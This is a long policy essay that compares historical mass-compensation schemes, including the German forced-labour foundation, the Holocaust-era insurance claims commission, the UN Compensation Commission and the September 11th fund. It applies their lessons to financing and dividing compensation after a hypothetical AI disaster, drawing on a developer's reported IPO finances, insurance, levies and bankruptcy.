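Suppose an organisation had DM 1 billion and expected to pay 200,000 people DM 5,000 each, with a first instalment of 35 percent. If 250,000 people eventually qualified, the first instalments would cost DM 437.5 million. Everyone could then receive another DM 2,250 from the remaining money, for a total of DM 4,000 each. If the organisation had paid the full DM 5,000 from the start, the last 50,000 people would have received nothing.

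The drawback of separate budgets was that two people with the same experience could receive different amounts because they had applied to different organisations.

More than two million people applied. By June 2007 the partner organisations had paid €4.4 billion to 1.66 million former forced labourers or their heirs in 98 countries, according to the EVZ Foundation's *Founding History*.

### What the companies got in return

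German industry had promoted the foundation as a quick way out of risky American trials, according to *Foundation Law for the Compensation of Forced Laborers Held to be Constitutional* (2000). The companies wanted what negotiators called "legal peace", and they got three kinds of protection.

Every applicant had to give up further claims against German companies, much as families did when they joined the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund. The waiver took effect with the first payment, before applicants knew how much the second would be. German law also barred other claims over Nazi injustice, even from people who had not signed a waiver. The US government promised to encourage American courts to dismiss any future case against a German company.

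The third promise was weaker than a guarantee, because American judges could have ignored it. Industry therefore insisted on seeing that it worked before any money was paid out. The foundation made its first payments in June 2001, ten months after the law took effect, once the German parliament was satisfied that companies were safe from lawsuits.

Four men who had worked for IG Farben at Auschwitz challenged the German bar in court. They wanted between DM 40,799 and DM 70,399 each, several times the foundation's maximum. The civil courts dismissed their case, and the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) refused to hear their complaint. Germany's highest civil court thought the exchange was fair because the men had lost claims that were generally too old to enforce, often against companies that no longer existed, and had gained a claim against a foundation with money.

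That defence is reasonable for most forced labourers but less convincing for people the foundation did not cover, because they lost the right to sue and received nothing in return.

IG Farben had struck a similar bargain in 1957. It paid DM 30 million to about 6,500 former prisoners, on condition that parliament pass a law protecting it from further claims.

### The insurance commission

Many Jewish families bought life insurance in the 1920s and 1930s to pay for a son's education or a daughter's dowry. Insurers never paid out on hundreds of thousands of these policies. In 1998 American insurance regulators, Jewish organisations, Israel and six European insurers set up the International Commission on Holocaust Era Insurance Claims. Lawrence Eagleburger, a former US secretary of state, chaired it.

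Claimants could apply for free, without producing a policy or knowing which company had sold it. About 60,000 of the 90,705 claims named no company, and researchers could not identify one. More than 31,000 of these claimants got a "humanitarian" payment of $1,000. When claimants named the company, only 39 percent of claims succeeded, with offers averaging about $22,000. According to people involved in the process, insurers had often already paid the rejected claims under earlier schemes.

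The main weakness was that the insurers themselves decided the claims made against them. In May 2001 newspapers reported that companies had rejected 95 percent of the first claims they processed. Investigators appointed by Eagleburger later found widespread mismanagement. The commission then began checking the companies' decisions and eventually reviewed about 30,000 of them. Its supporters reply that no insurer would have joined without keeping control, and that most claimants would have done worse in court, where they would have needed much stronger evidence.

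Critics also complained about high running costs. Insurers contributed about $550 million. Offers to claimants came to $306 million, and a separate fund for survivors' welfare and Holocaust education received $169 million. If those totals are comparable, up to $75 million was left for administration. That would be about $830 per claim, nearly as much as a humanitarian payment. But searching archives in 15 countries was expensive, and without that work many claimants would have received only $1,000 or nothing.

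Estimates of what insurers still owed ranged from $2 billion to $200 billion, mainly because nobody agreed how to convert the value of old policies into modern money. A dollar from 1938 is worth about $18 today if it grows with American consumer prices, $70 if it had been invested in government bonds and $5,096 if it had been invested in shares. The commission mostly used bond rates. Its offers covered no more than about 15 percent of even the insurers' own estimate of $2 billion to $3 billion. *Testimony of Lawrence Eagleburger from Holocaust Era Insurance Restitution After ICHEIC* still calls the commission "largely successful", and its defenders say the total was low because there were too few claimants.

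Claimants who disagreed with the International Commission on Holocaust Era Insurance Claims had no other recourse. In 2003 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that would have forced insurers to publish details of Holocaust-era policies, because the law conflicted with the president's policy of settling claims through the commission. Another federal court later used the same reasoning to end lawsuits against insurers.

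### Fixed sums, excluded groups and late payments

The Swiss banks and the plaintiffs settled for $1.25 billion sixteen months before the auditors reported. The auditors valued the victims' accounts alone at between $642 million and $1.36 billion. Judge Korman accepted that the plaintiffs would have received far more "in a perfectly just world", but thought the settlement was the most their lawyers could achieve. The fixed total did little harm to account holders, because the tribunal could identify owners or heirs for only about $720 million.

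In Germany the cap probably did reduce payments. The average payment was about €2,650. If the 130,681 Jewish survivors who were sent a second instalment received the full €7,700 each, everyone else averaged about €2,200, which is less than DM 5,000 (€2,556).

Most prisoners of war could not claim from the German foundation. The usual justification is that international law let states put prisoners of war to work, but this is a weak reason to exclude Soviet prisoners, whom Germany starved and worked to death in huge numbers. The Swiss banks settlement paid most benefits only to people whom the Nazis had persecuted as Jews, Roma, Jehovah's Witnesses, homosexuals or disabled people, so a Polish Catholic forced labourer could usually claim from the German foundation but not from the Swiss settlement.

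Most victims died too early to receive anything. The Nazis forced some 26 million people to work, according to DW, so the German foundation made about one payment for every 16 workers. Heirs could claim only if the worker had died after 15 February 1999. Günter Saathoff, one of the foundation's trustees, said it had paid more than 99 percent of those who qualified, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Forced Nazi laborers' compensation from German government fund nears $6 billion*. The foundation was therefore good at finding eligible people, but the 99 percent figure excludes workers who died before the cutoff.

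None of the companies had to admit legal liability. German firms acknowledged only a "historic responsibility", and Chancellor Angela Merkel described the payments as "humanitarian aid", according to Reuters' *Germany ends war chapter with "slave fund" closure* (2007). A court judgment would have been a plainer statement that the companies had done wrong. But the foundation says that for many people the recognition mattered at least as much as the money. The Swiss process produced a fuller record, because the tribunal published written decisions and Korman later described "decades of improper behavior" by the banks.

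### A similar fund after an AI disaster

After the hypothetical disaster, other AI companies might fear lawsuits, bans on similar products or a loss of public trust. Suppose ten of them each saw a 2 percent chance of losing $50 billion. Each would have a financial reason to pay up to $1 billion for protection. If all ten paid the full amount and the developer's home state matched their $10 billion, the commission would have $60 billion instead of $40 billion and could pay 30 cents on the dollar instead of 20. The forty affected governments should not provide the matching money, because they are claimants and would partly be paying themselves.

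The fund should protect only companies that contribute, so that none can wait for the others to pay. It should also protect them only from claims over this disaster. AI companies would still be selling AI models, and they would have less reason to make those models safe if they were also protected from future claims. Protecting German companies could not encourage more forced labour, because it had ended in 1945.

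The companies would negotiate only if someone could credibly threaten them. The wartime facts were the same in 1966 as in 1998, but by 1998 survivors had found a judge who would hear them and officials who could restrict the banks' business. An AI developer's home courts might put similar pressure on it, but its government could close them to these claims, much as American policy ended the insurance lawsuits. The forty governments would then have to rely on their own courts and on their ability to restrict the developer's access to their customers. They should negotiate together, because a small country has little leverage alone.

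The AI developer is a harder case than the Swiss banks because it could not pay what it owed. The banks could comfortably afford their settlement, and German industry's share averaged less than DM 800,000 per contributor. If the governments gave the developer full protection in exchange for $40 billion they could have seized anyway, they would be giving up its future profits.

Victims of an AI disaster would also have more to lose from a quick settlement than forced labourers did. Nazi forced labour ended in 1945, so negotiators knew that the number of victims would not grow. After an AI disaster, new victims could come forward for months, such as people whose cancer screenings were cancelled. Victims' claims would also be recent and worth more in court than most forced labourers' claims were by 2000.

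The commission could therefore pause lawsuits when companies make their first payment and grant permanent protection only after it has counted the claims. A $60 billion fund would pay 40 cents on the dollar if valid losses matched the negotiators' estimate of $150 billion, but only 30 cents if they reached $200 billion. Companies could agree in advance to add 10 cents for every dollar of valid losses above the estimate, which in this case would raise another $5 billion and bring the payment to 32.5 cents. They should also have to hand over their logs before receiving protection, because the Swiss banks settled first and the tribunal then spent years asking for records.

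## Who could pay for an AI catastrophe

Under a settlement, victims can collect only the money that a developer has or can raise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had to disclose its finances when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Those disclosures give a rough idea of how much victims might collect from a leading developer.

### What a developer owns

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It then expected about $79.4 billion from the share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and raised $26 billion more from a group of technology companies. If it had spent nothing in the meantime, it would have had about $237 billion, more than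 the $200 billion of valid losses in the example.

But Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments outside that total. A commission that started collecting two years after a disaster could find much less than $237 billion. The developer in the example, with $40 billion within reach, is either a smaller company or one that has already spent most of its cash.

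American rules require audited annual accounts in a share offering, so Anthropic's latest audited year should be 2025, when it had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion. These audited figures are the least useful for judging what the company could pay, but its third-quarter results for 2026 are unaudited. Press accounts of the filing also disagree about its cash. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts it at $122 billion, while Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* gives $131.7 billion for the end of June.

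Victims could not expect much money from the sale of Anthropic's data centres, because other companies own most of the servers it uses. Anthropic rents most of its computing power and spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, as Tully notes. The AI model itself might be worth more, but governments may not want it sold after it has caused a catastrophe, such as a shutdown of hospitals.

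Insurance would not add much either. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Other businesses are losing cover too. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in American general liability policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

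### Why a trillion-dollar valuation does not pay victims

Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, or $1.5 trillion including shares promised to employees and others. Including those promised shares, the company was worth around $2 trillion after the first day of trading. That value belongs to the shareholders, and the company receives money from its shares only when it sells new ones.

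Shareholders also have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. If an AI disaster made those stakes worthless, neither would owe the victims anything as a shareholder. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, but American bankruptcy law generally does not let a failed company enforce an investor's promise to buy its shares.

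Valuations can also fall quickly. Before Anthropic's initial public offering, some investors cut their estimate of its value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, although nothing had gone wrong with its AI models.

A company's high valuation helps it compensate victims if investors expect the business to survive, because it can then sell new shares or give some to victims. PG&E, a Californian electricity company, went bankrupt in 2019 after its equipment started deadly wildfires. It settled with the victims for $13.5 billion, half in its own shares. Those shares had value because Californians still had to buy electricity from PG&E, whereas an AI developer's customers can usually switch to a rival.

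### What bankruptcy would leave

A developer that owed far more than it owned would probably file for bankruptcy. In the United States, filing stops most lawsuits and seizures, and the court then pays creditors in a fixed order. Secured creditors, who have a legal right to a particular asset, are paid first, up to the value of that asset. The costs of the bankruptcy, along with some wages and taxes, come next. Victims normally share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors, and shareholders receive money only if all creditors have been paid in full.

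The $40 billion in the example could come about like this, ignoring the costs of the bankruptcy:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Cash and other assets | $60 billion |
| Assets pledged to secured lenders | −$10 billion |
| Left for everyone else | $50 billion |
| Victims' claims | $200 billion |
| Suppliers' claims | $50 billion |
| Payment per dollar owed | 20 cents |
| **Victims receive** | **$40 billion** |

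The result depends on how much the developer owes its suppliers. Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion, or 70 percent, of its $630 billion in major computing deals. Its suppliers could not claim all of that in a bankruptcy, because they would normally have to deduct what they earned by renting the same computers to someone else. But an AI disaster might leave few other customers. If the suppliers in the example were owed $200 billion instead of $50 billion, victims would receive $25 billion, or 12.5 cents on the dollar.

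Bankruptcy could also keep victims from sharing in the business's later profits. A court can sell a failed company's AI model and customer contracts to a new owner free of most old debts, and the engineers can go to work for that owner. The victims would share only the sale price.

### Two levies for the remaining $160 billion

The forty governments could try to collect the remaining $160 billion from future revenue, either the developer's or the whole industry's. The table assumes annual revenue of $100 billion for the developer and $400 billion for the industry, with no interest:

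| Levy | Raised each year | Time to raise $160 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 percent of the developer's revenue | $5 billion | 32 years |
| The same, if its revenue halves after the disaster | $2.5 billion | 64 years |
| 3 percent of the industry's revenue | $12 billion | just over 13 years |

The assumed revenue of $100 billion a year is high but not absurd, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. If the developer's revenue started at $100 billion and grew by 10 percent a year, the 5 percent levy would take about 15 years instead of 32.

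A small levy on revenue can be a heavy burden for a company with little or no profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A 5 percent levy would have cost $814 million and more than doubled that loss. Developers would probably raise their prices to cover some of the cost, so customers in the affected countries, such as hospitals and shops, would pay part of their own compensation.

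The larger risk is that the developer has no revenue left. Unlike a state with oil reserves, it depends on customers and engineers who can leave. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many of its customers can cut their spending at any time. If the developer in the example closed after five years, its levy would have raised at most $25 billion.

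An industry levy would still raise money if the developer responsible collapsed, because that developer's former customers would probably buy from rivals that also paid the levy. But those rivals would object to paying for a disaster they did not cause. Several proposals address this objection, mostly by getting developers to agree to pay before anyone knows which of them will cause a disaster.

### Compulsory insurance with government support

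Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that no government can credibly promise to ignore the victims of a major disaster. Since the government will probably end up paying, Trout proposes that it charge developers in advance. A developer would pay the government a fee before training a powerful AI model, and the government would cover losses too large for insurers. The fee would rise with the computing power used and the estimated risk.

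To estimate the risk, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers. Developers would have a reason to give low numbers, since the estimates would affect their fees. Trout therefore proposes paying respondents more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, which in theory rewards honesty as long as most other respondents are honest. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing, and a fee worth billions would give a developer a strong incentive to manipulate it.

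The main weakness for victims is that Trout would spend the fees on public programmes such as safety research. This might prevent a disaster, but it would leave no reserve for compensation if one happened, so taxpayers would have to pay.

American nuclear law, one of Trout's precedents, does provide money for victims. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute. Together these would provide roughly $16 billion. The law caps the operators' liability at that amount and leaves any further losses to Congress.

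Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes. The best insurer, in Trout's view, would be a mutual, which the insured companies own together. Its members would pay for each other's disasters, so they would have a reason to inspect each other's safety work. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurance company it owned alone, since it would then be insuring itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in AI insurance, although the company did not fund the article, according to its text.

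Large risks usually need several sources of money arranged in a "tower", in which each layer starts paying when the one below it runs out. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think that insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they shared data and agreed on standards. For society-wide disasters, they suggest adding a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and government support. In the example, a tower might look like this:

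| Layer | Losses it would cover |
|---|---:|
| Developer | First $1 billion |
| Ordinary insurers | Next $4 billion |
| Developers' mutual | Next $15 billion |
| Catastrophe bonds | Next $5 billion |
| Government | Next $75 billion |
| No cover | Last $100 billion |

The layer sizes are invented, but any layered scheme with a cap leaves the worst losses uncovered. Unlike the nuclear bargain, the treaty could still cap what the insurers and the government pay without also capping what the developer owes.

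A mutual would take time to build. Five developers each contributing $500 million a year would need six years to save $15 billion. They would also be insuring very similar risks. Trout and colleagues point out that three companies supply the AI models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could cause losses among customers everywhere. A single disaster could also cut all the members' revenue just when the mutual needed more money from them.

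### Making rival developers pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes that the other leading developers cover what the responsible one cannot pay. A formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue would estimate how risky each company was, and riskier companies would pay more. If $160 billion remained unpaid and three rivals had shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, they would owe $80 billion, $48 billion and $32 billion.

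Critics could say that making rival developers pay encourages recklessness, because each developer knows that others will pay for its mistakes. Friedman's simplest answer is that the rivals should pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. But this could destroy a company whose engineers know how to prevent the next disaster, so Friedman also considers letting the rivals pay earlier, as a loan that the company must repay.

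Friedman argues that the companies would monitor each other and share safety tools to protect their own money. This is plausible for published safety practices but less so for secret training runs, because companies would have to show competitors their most valuable work.

Bills of this size could also bankrupt careful companies. The American insurance funds that Friedman uses as a model normally limit what each insurer pays in a year, and an AI fund would need a similar limit. With a limit of 3 percent of revenue, the fund would raise the same $12 billion a year as the industry levy, if the law covered every major developer. A law in only one country would miss foreign developers and give them a cost advantage.

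### Catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil, writing for AI Frontiers, propose raising money from investors before a disaster. A separate company would hold the money in safe assets, and AI developers would pay the investors a yearly return. If a defined disaster occurred, some or all of the investors' money would go towards compensation.

Investors would want a high return for this risk. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year and add four to six times that amount to attract buyers, which gives a yearly cost of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million in bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

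The main advantage is that the money would exist before a disaster and the developer's creditors could not take it. But $500 million is 0.25% of the losses in the example. Covering the missing $160 billion at the same prices would cost developers $16 billion to $22 billion a year, even if no disaster happened. That is more than the $12 billion a year the industry levy would raise, and the levy would be due only after a disaster.

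The bonds would also need a clear rule for when to pay. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of computing power, would be faster, but the amount might not match the harm. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, with a technical failure locking the money in an account until a court confirms liability, though victims would still have to wait for the court.

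### Strict liability and foreign victims

The model bill in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make it much easier for victims to win a case against a developer. They would not have to prove a defect or carelessness, and the developer could not argue that its model had acted on its own. The bill applies when a powerful AI model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes $1 billion of property damage, and the example meets all of these tests.

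Under the bill, if several developers had built the model, each would be liable for the full amount, and they would have to divide the cost among themselves. This would help victims if a small company had adapted a much richer company's model. Developers that released a model's weights to the public would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers.

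The main objection to the bill is that victims owed $200 billion could not collect most of it from a company with $40 billion. The bill's published summary mentions neither compulsory insurance nor a compensation fund. Supporters can reply that the threat of ruin would make developers more careful, but that threat stops growing once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company.

Foreign victims would be in a weak position under most of these plans. The model bill, Friedman's proposal and Trout's government scheme would each work through one country's law, and none sets out terms for people harmed abroad. Foreigners can often sue in American courts, but judges can send such cases to other countries. In 1986 an American court sent the lawsuits over the Bhopal gas disaster to India, even though the parent company was American.

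A mutual insurer or a catastrophe bond could pay foreign victims more easily, because its contract can cover losses anywhere. But developers would have to choose worldwide cover, and they would probably buy the cheapest policy the law allowed. The forty governments should therefore require worldwide cover from any developer that does business with them.

### The case for money from the home state

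The developer's home state could borrow the missing $160 billion and pay it at once, whereas no insurer or mutual could raise that much so quickly. If the home state had about 130 million households, as the United States does, the debt would be roughly $1,200 per household.

There is a reasonable argument that the government of the developer's home country should pay. It would have collected taxes from the developer and benefited from having a leading AI industry, and it was better placed than any other government to supervise the company. If it paid nothing, the cost would fall on victims and taxpayers in countries that had much less control over the developer.

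The objection to a government rescue is that investors keep the profits when an AI model succeeds and taxpayers bear the losses when it fails. Investors who expected a rescue would also have less reason to demand safety. This objection is strong if the government gives the money away, but much weaker if it lends the money with conditions. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took a stake of almost 80 percent in the company and eventually recovered more than it had spent.

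Once the developer's shareholders had lost their investment, the home state could pay the victims and recover the money through the industry levy. At 4 percent interest, a levy raising $12 billion a year would repay $160 billion in a little under 20 years. The state would bear the risk that AI revenue collapsed, which is fairer than leaving that risk with injured people who need treatment now. But the forty governments cannot rely on this plan unless the home state has agreed to it in a treaty.

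### A hold on payment like the oil account

The forty governments could copy the UN's oil account by taking the levy out of customers' payments to an AI developer before the developer received them. This would not require the cooperation of the developer's home state. If a hospital in Jakarta owed a developer $100,000, it would pay $97,000 to the developer and $3,000 to the compensation fund.

But the forty governments could collect only on sales in their own countries. If those sales made up 30 percent of the industry's revenue, a 3 percent levy would raise $3.6 billion a year and take 44 years to reach $160 billion. The governments would need a 10 percent levy to raise $12 billion a year.

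Developers could respond by leaving those markets, much as Saddam Hussein refused for years to sell oil on the UN's terms. The developers' home state could also threaten trade sanctions. In 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after the United States broke off trade talks over it. Forty governments acting together would be harder to intimidate than one, especially if they included several rich countries.

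A licence would give victims a stronger claim if it required the developer to pledge assets to an independent trust for them, as well as to accept liability in advance. In the bankruptcy example, pledging the $50 billion not already promised to lenders would give victims all of it instead of $40 billion. Suppliers would then receive nothing, so they would probably charge the developer more or demand security of their own.

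The best long-term arrangement would be an international fund that the industry pays into in advance. The funds for oil-tanker spills are a useful precedent. Companies that receive oil by sea in member countries finance these funds, which compensate victims when a shipowner cannot pay enough. The funds pay at most about $1 billion per spill, which is small compared with the AI example, but victims in any member country can claim.

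If the AI industry contributed 1 percent of its revenue, assumed to be $400 billion a year, it would raise $4 billion a year, or $40 billion in ten years. That $40 billion would let the commission in the example initially pay 40 cents on the dollar instead of 20. An independent trustee should hold the money outside the developers' home countries, so that no bankruptcy court or government could divert it.

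If a disaster happened in the fund's second year, the fund would hold at most $8 billion. The treaty should therefore let the fund borrow against its future contributions, with member governments guaranteeing the loans. Lenders would want assurance that developers would keep contributing even after a disaster they had no part in, so each developer's licence should depend on making those payments.

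## Who is paid first when the money runs short

Until a levy or a fund brings in more, the commission in the AI example has $40 billion to cover $200 billion of valid losses. The UNCC faced a similar shortage. Shortly before it approved its first awards in 1994, it expected them to far exceed the money available at any one time, so its Governing Council wrote rules on who would be paid first.

### Equal payments in rounds

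The UN Compensation Commission's Governing Council decided to pay successful claimants in rounds, with the same amount for each claimant in a round and a larger amount in the next. Under its *Priority of Payment and Payment Mechanism* (1994), people who had fled, been injured, lost a relative or lost up to $100,000 each received $2,500, or their whole award if it was smaller, before anyone else was paid.

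The main stages, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *Priority of Payment and Payment Mechanisms*, were:

| Decision | Claims | Payment on each claim |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (1994) | A, B and C | $2,500 |
| 73 (1999) | A, C, D, E and F | Up to $25,000, then up to $75,000 more |
| 100 (2000) | D, E and F | Up to $5 million, then rounds of up to $10 million |
| 197 (2003) | New awards in all categories | Rounds of up to $100,000, with a limit of $200 million a quarter |
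| 256 (2005) | All unpaid awards | Rounds of up to $2 million |
| 267 (2009) | The last nine awards | Rounds of up to $10 million |

Payments began in June 1994, and the first phase distributed more than $3 billion to about 1.5 million people. The UNCC also paid all the death and injury awards in category B in full by the end of 1996. These awards came to only $13.4 million.

The other "urgent" claimants waited much longer for the rest of their money. A family awarded $50,000 in category C would have received $2,500 and nothing more until the second phase began in September 1999, nine years after the invasion.

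By then companies and governments were waiting too. In the UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the priority of payment and payment mechanism* (1999), the Governing Council said it wanted to give them "meaningful compensation" while finishing categories A and C by the end of 2002. A payment of $25,000 settled most individual awards but made little difference to a company owed $100 million. The Commission finished paying the regular claims in categories A and C in September 2000, more than two years early.

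In the third phase, the UN Compensation Commission paid over $9 billion to about 8,000 claimants with larger awards. Under its *Decision concerning the priority of payment and payment mechanism* (2002), newly approved claimants received their first payment before others received another, which reduced how much a company lost by having its claim decided late.

When the Security Council cut the oil levy in 2003, the Governing Council went back to small rounds of payments. The UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the extension of the temporary payment mechanism* (2004) included a catch-up rule, under which no claimant could receive more until every other unpaid claimant had received as much. If two firms had each won $1 million, and the first had already received $300,000 when the second's award was approved, the second would receive $300,000 before the first received any more.

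When claimants receive equal payments, the largest awards are paid off last. In April 2009 the UNCC had $300 million for ten Kuwaiti awards. It paid $2 million to each of the nine with more than $500 million outstanding and up to $282 million to the tenth, according to UN Geneva (2009). After that, the nine received $10 million at a time, in rounds repeated within each quarter until that quarter's money ran out. The UNCC finished paying the largest award, $14.7 billion to the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation, in January 2022.

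By March 2005 the UN Compensation Commission had paid about $19 billion of the $52.1 billion it had awarded, according to its *Governing Council of United Nations Compensation Commission Has Concluded Its Fifty-Fifth Session* (2005). A worker with a $4,000 award had received the full amount more than four years earlier. If the commission had paid everyone the same percentage, that worker would have had only about $1,460 by March 2005. Paying displaced workers before state oil companies is easy to defend, because a state oil company can borrow while it waits and a displaced worker usually can't.

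Iraq eventually paid every award, so the order only affected how long each claimant waited. In the AI example, the other $160 billion may never arrive, and the claimants due to be paid last may get nothing more.

### A first payment followed by equal percentages

American law sets the order of payment when the Foreign Claims Settlement Commission has approved more in claims than a foreign government has paid in a settlement. Under the International Claims Settlement Act of 1949, claimants generally receive the first $1,000 of their awards, or the whole award if it is smaller. The Treasury then divides the remaining money pro rata, paying each claimant the same percentage of what they are still owed.

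Suppose a fund has $25,000 for three awards totalling $113,000. The first payments cost $3,000, which leaves $22,000 for the $110,000 still owed, or 20 percent:

| Award | First payment | 20 percent of the rest | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| $11,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| $101,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 |

The person with the smallest award is paid in full, but the largest claimant still receives most of the money. Under the UNCC's equal rounds, the $25,000 would instead have paid the middle award of $11,000 in full, and the largest claimant would have received only $13,000.

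### The September 11th fund's shortage

Congress reopened the VCF in 2011 for people made ill by toxins from the attacks. By the end of 2015 it had given the reopened fund $7.375 billion and set a filing deadline of December 2020. In February 2018 the fund expected to spend $7.295 billion, just within its limit. A year later the estimate was $11.991 billion (Bhattacharyya, in *September 11th Victim Compensation Fund Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya Testifies*).

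The estimate rose by 64 percent, largely because of illnesses that appeared late. Nobody knew how many people had been exposed to the toxins, and the resulting cancers can take many years to develop. The fund had received 610 death claims by the end of 2015 and 2,252 by May 2019. The Congressional Budget Office had expected between 2,500 and 10,000 cancer awards by 2025, but the fund had already found more than 8,800 cancer patients eligible by mid-2019.

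Many forecasts that looked sound also left out people who were already ill but didn't know they could claim. Some thought the fund was only for New York's emergency workers, and even the FBI did not realise until fairly recently that its employees might qualify.

In October 2018 the fund warned that its money might run short and asked the public how to divide what was left. Bhattacharyya (2019), in *Message from Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya*, thought this had probably added to the rush by prompting many people to file sooner. The fund received 4,800 compensation forms in January 2019 alone, compared with about 19,000 in its first five years.

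On 15 February 2019 Bhattacharyya announced that the fund would cut awards by 50 percent for claims submitted for review by 1 February, and by 70 percent for later ones. The cutoff had already passed, so nobody could rush to meet it. But someone who filed on 2 February would receive 40 percent less, before any deductions, than someone with the same illness who had filed a day earlier.

Deductions made the cuts harsher. The fund still had to subtract other benefits in full, now from the reduced award. Suppose the fund calculated a loss of $250,000 and the claimant had received $100,000 in benefits:

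| Cut | Reduced loss | After subtracting benefits |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| 50 percent | $125,000 | $25,000 |
| 70 percent | $75,000 | $0 |

Bhattacharyya had also considered cutting only the highest awards, which would have fallen mainly on people too ill to work, and paying in full until the money ran out, which would have left later claimants with nothing. A percentage cut was the fairest choice for claims the fund had not yet decided, but it could not make those awards equal to the ones already paid.

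The early claimants had an unfair advantage at that point. The fund had paid more than 9,000 early claims in full, according to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *Seventh Annual Status Report*. If it had known the final cost from the start, it could have paid everyone about 62 percent of their claim. The early claimants had done nothing wrong, but neither had the later ones, since a firefighter diagnosed with cancer in 2019 could not have claimed for it in 2014. Asking sick people to return their money would have been cruel, so the only good remedies were to find more money or to have held some back earlier.

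On 29 July 2019 the president signed a law that gave the fund whatever money it needed and moved the deadline to October 2090 (Bhattacharyya 2019, *A Message from Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya*). By early September the fund had restored $193.7 million of reduced awards, so the advantage lasted only a few months (Bhattacharyya 2019, *Message from Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya*).

By the end of 2023 the reopened fund had awarded $12.8 billion to 56,640 people, according to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *2023 VCF Annual report*. That was already more than the estimate that had led to the cuts, although the later deadline had also let more people claim. An international commission would have no single legislature to give it more money if it ran short.

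### Three ways to divide $40 billion

The simplest method for the AI example is to pay everyone the same 20 percent. Alternatively, the commission could pay individuals in full, which costs $25 billion for the deaths, injuries and small losses. Firms and governments would share the rest:

$15 billion ÷ $175 billion = 8.6 percent

It could also follow the American model with a larger first payment of up to $10,000 each:

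| Claims | First payments | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deaths | 10,000 × $10,000 | $0.1 billion |
| Injuries | 200,000 × $10,000 | $2 billion |
| Small individual losses | 5,000,000 × $2,000 | $10 billion |
| Firms | 50,000 × $10,000 | $0.5 billion |
| Governments | 40 × $10,000 | $0.0004 billion |
| **Total** | | **$12.6 billion** |

This leaves $27.4 billion for the remaining $187.4 billion of losses, or 14.6 percent. An average claimant would receive:

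| Claimant | 20 percent for everyone | Individuals in full | First $10,000, then 14.6 percent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bereaved family | $100,000 | $500,000 | $81,600 |
| Injured person | $10,000 | $50,000 | $15,800 |
| Market trader | $400 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Firm | $300,000 | $129,000 | $228,000 |
| Government | $500 million | $214 million | $366 million |

A first payment leaves each bereaved family with $18,400 less than pure pro-rata payment would. The family receives $10,000 plus 14.6 percent of the remaining $490,000, for a total of about $81,600. Under pure pro-rata payment, it would receive 20 percent of the whole $500,000, or $100,000.

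The first payment raises the total paid to the five million people with small losses from $2 billion to $10 billion. Anyone who lost more than about $159,000 is worse off, because being paid a lower percentage of the rest of their loss takes away more than the first payment adds. That includes the average bereaved family as well as the average firm and government.

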